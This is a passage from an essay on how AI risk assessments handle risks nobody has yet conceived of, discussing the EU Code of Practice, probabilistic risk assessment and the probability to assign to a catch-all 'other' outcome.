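The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a chapter for the developers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that signs must identify the systemic risks its model might pose, estimate how likely and how severe they are, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they aren't. It repeats this until every identified risk is acceptable. The procedure depends heavily on identifying risks, because a risk that nobody has identified can't hold up a release.

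In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule a risk out. That exception doesn't help with unconceived risks, because nobody can rule out a risk they haven't thought of. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has written an example of a framework that a company might adopt under the Code. It includes safety margins and open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". Open-ended testing is more promising than safety margins for finding new risks, since testers who only check a list will miss risks that aren't on it.

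Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use for nuclear plants, to AI. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and offer a way to sample the possibilities. Assessors work through four kinds of feature: what the system can do, what it knows, what its tools and surroundings allow, and which parts of society it affects. Each kind is divided into increasingly specific entries. The most specific are only examples, and assessors must add to them from incident records, hazard lists in other fields and their own ideas.

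One technique is to imagine a single feature at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask which new harms become possible. For example, an assessor might ask what today's systems could do to a society whose shared sources of knowledge had badly weakened. This seems a good way to turn coarse entries into detailed ones, and two of the three surprises above were at least partly cases where a coarse entry lacked detail.

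It is less clear that the method can find risks no one has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues claim that it uncovers risks that people either are unaware of or don't understand, but not both. For risks that people neither know of nor understand, they recommend continued exploration and an "ample buffer" in the assessment. This buffer serves as a catch-all, and someone still has to decide how big it should be.

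The categories also overlap on purpose, so that a hazard is less likely to fall in a gap between them. That makes sense for a search, but adding up the probabilities of the entries would count some futures twice.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts. They warn that a model covering only a fraction of the possible scenarios may systematically underestimate the total risk, so many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. Lower bounds can help a regulator compare two safety measures, but they are less useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. There is also no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

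Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions, and say that agreement among them should increase confidence. I doubt this holds for missing scenarios. If every modeller has left out the same scenario, the models' estimates can agree closely and all be too low.

### What three cases can show about the catch-all

None of the three surprises was clearly unconceived. If they were a random sample of AI surprises, this would be weak evidence that few AI surprises are unconceived. If half of all AI surprises were unconceived, a random sample of three would include no unconceived ones one time in eight. If 63 per cent were, this would still happen about one time in twenty.

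These cases aren't a random sample, though. Like Iceland's hydropower plant, they are memorable because something unexpected mattered, so we can't use them to estimate how often surprises happen. People may write more about surprises that fit a worry they already had, and the sample leaves out anything nobody has noticed yet. The cases also concern behaviour and routes to catastrophe, and researchers can miss a route without missing the outcome.

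The probability for the field's "other" entry is the chance of a surprise multiplied by the share of surprises that are unconceived. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 0.3 chance that AI's eventual outcome will be one the field had left off its lists or barely considered. If a fifth of such outcomes are unconceived, "other" should get 0.06, and if 63 per cent are, it should get 0.19. The three cases can't rule out either share, and the 0.3 is a guess. Someone could estimate the share better by drawing AI incidents at random from a public record and giving judges a mix of texts written before and after them, with the dates removed. The judges would decide which descriptions fit each incident closely enough to win a bet.
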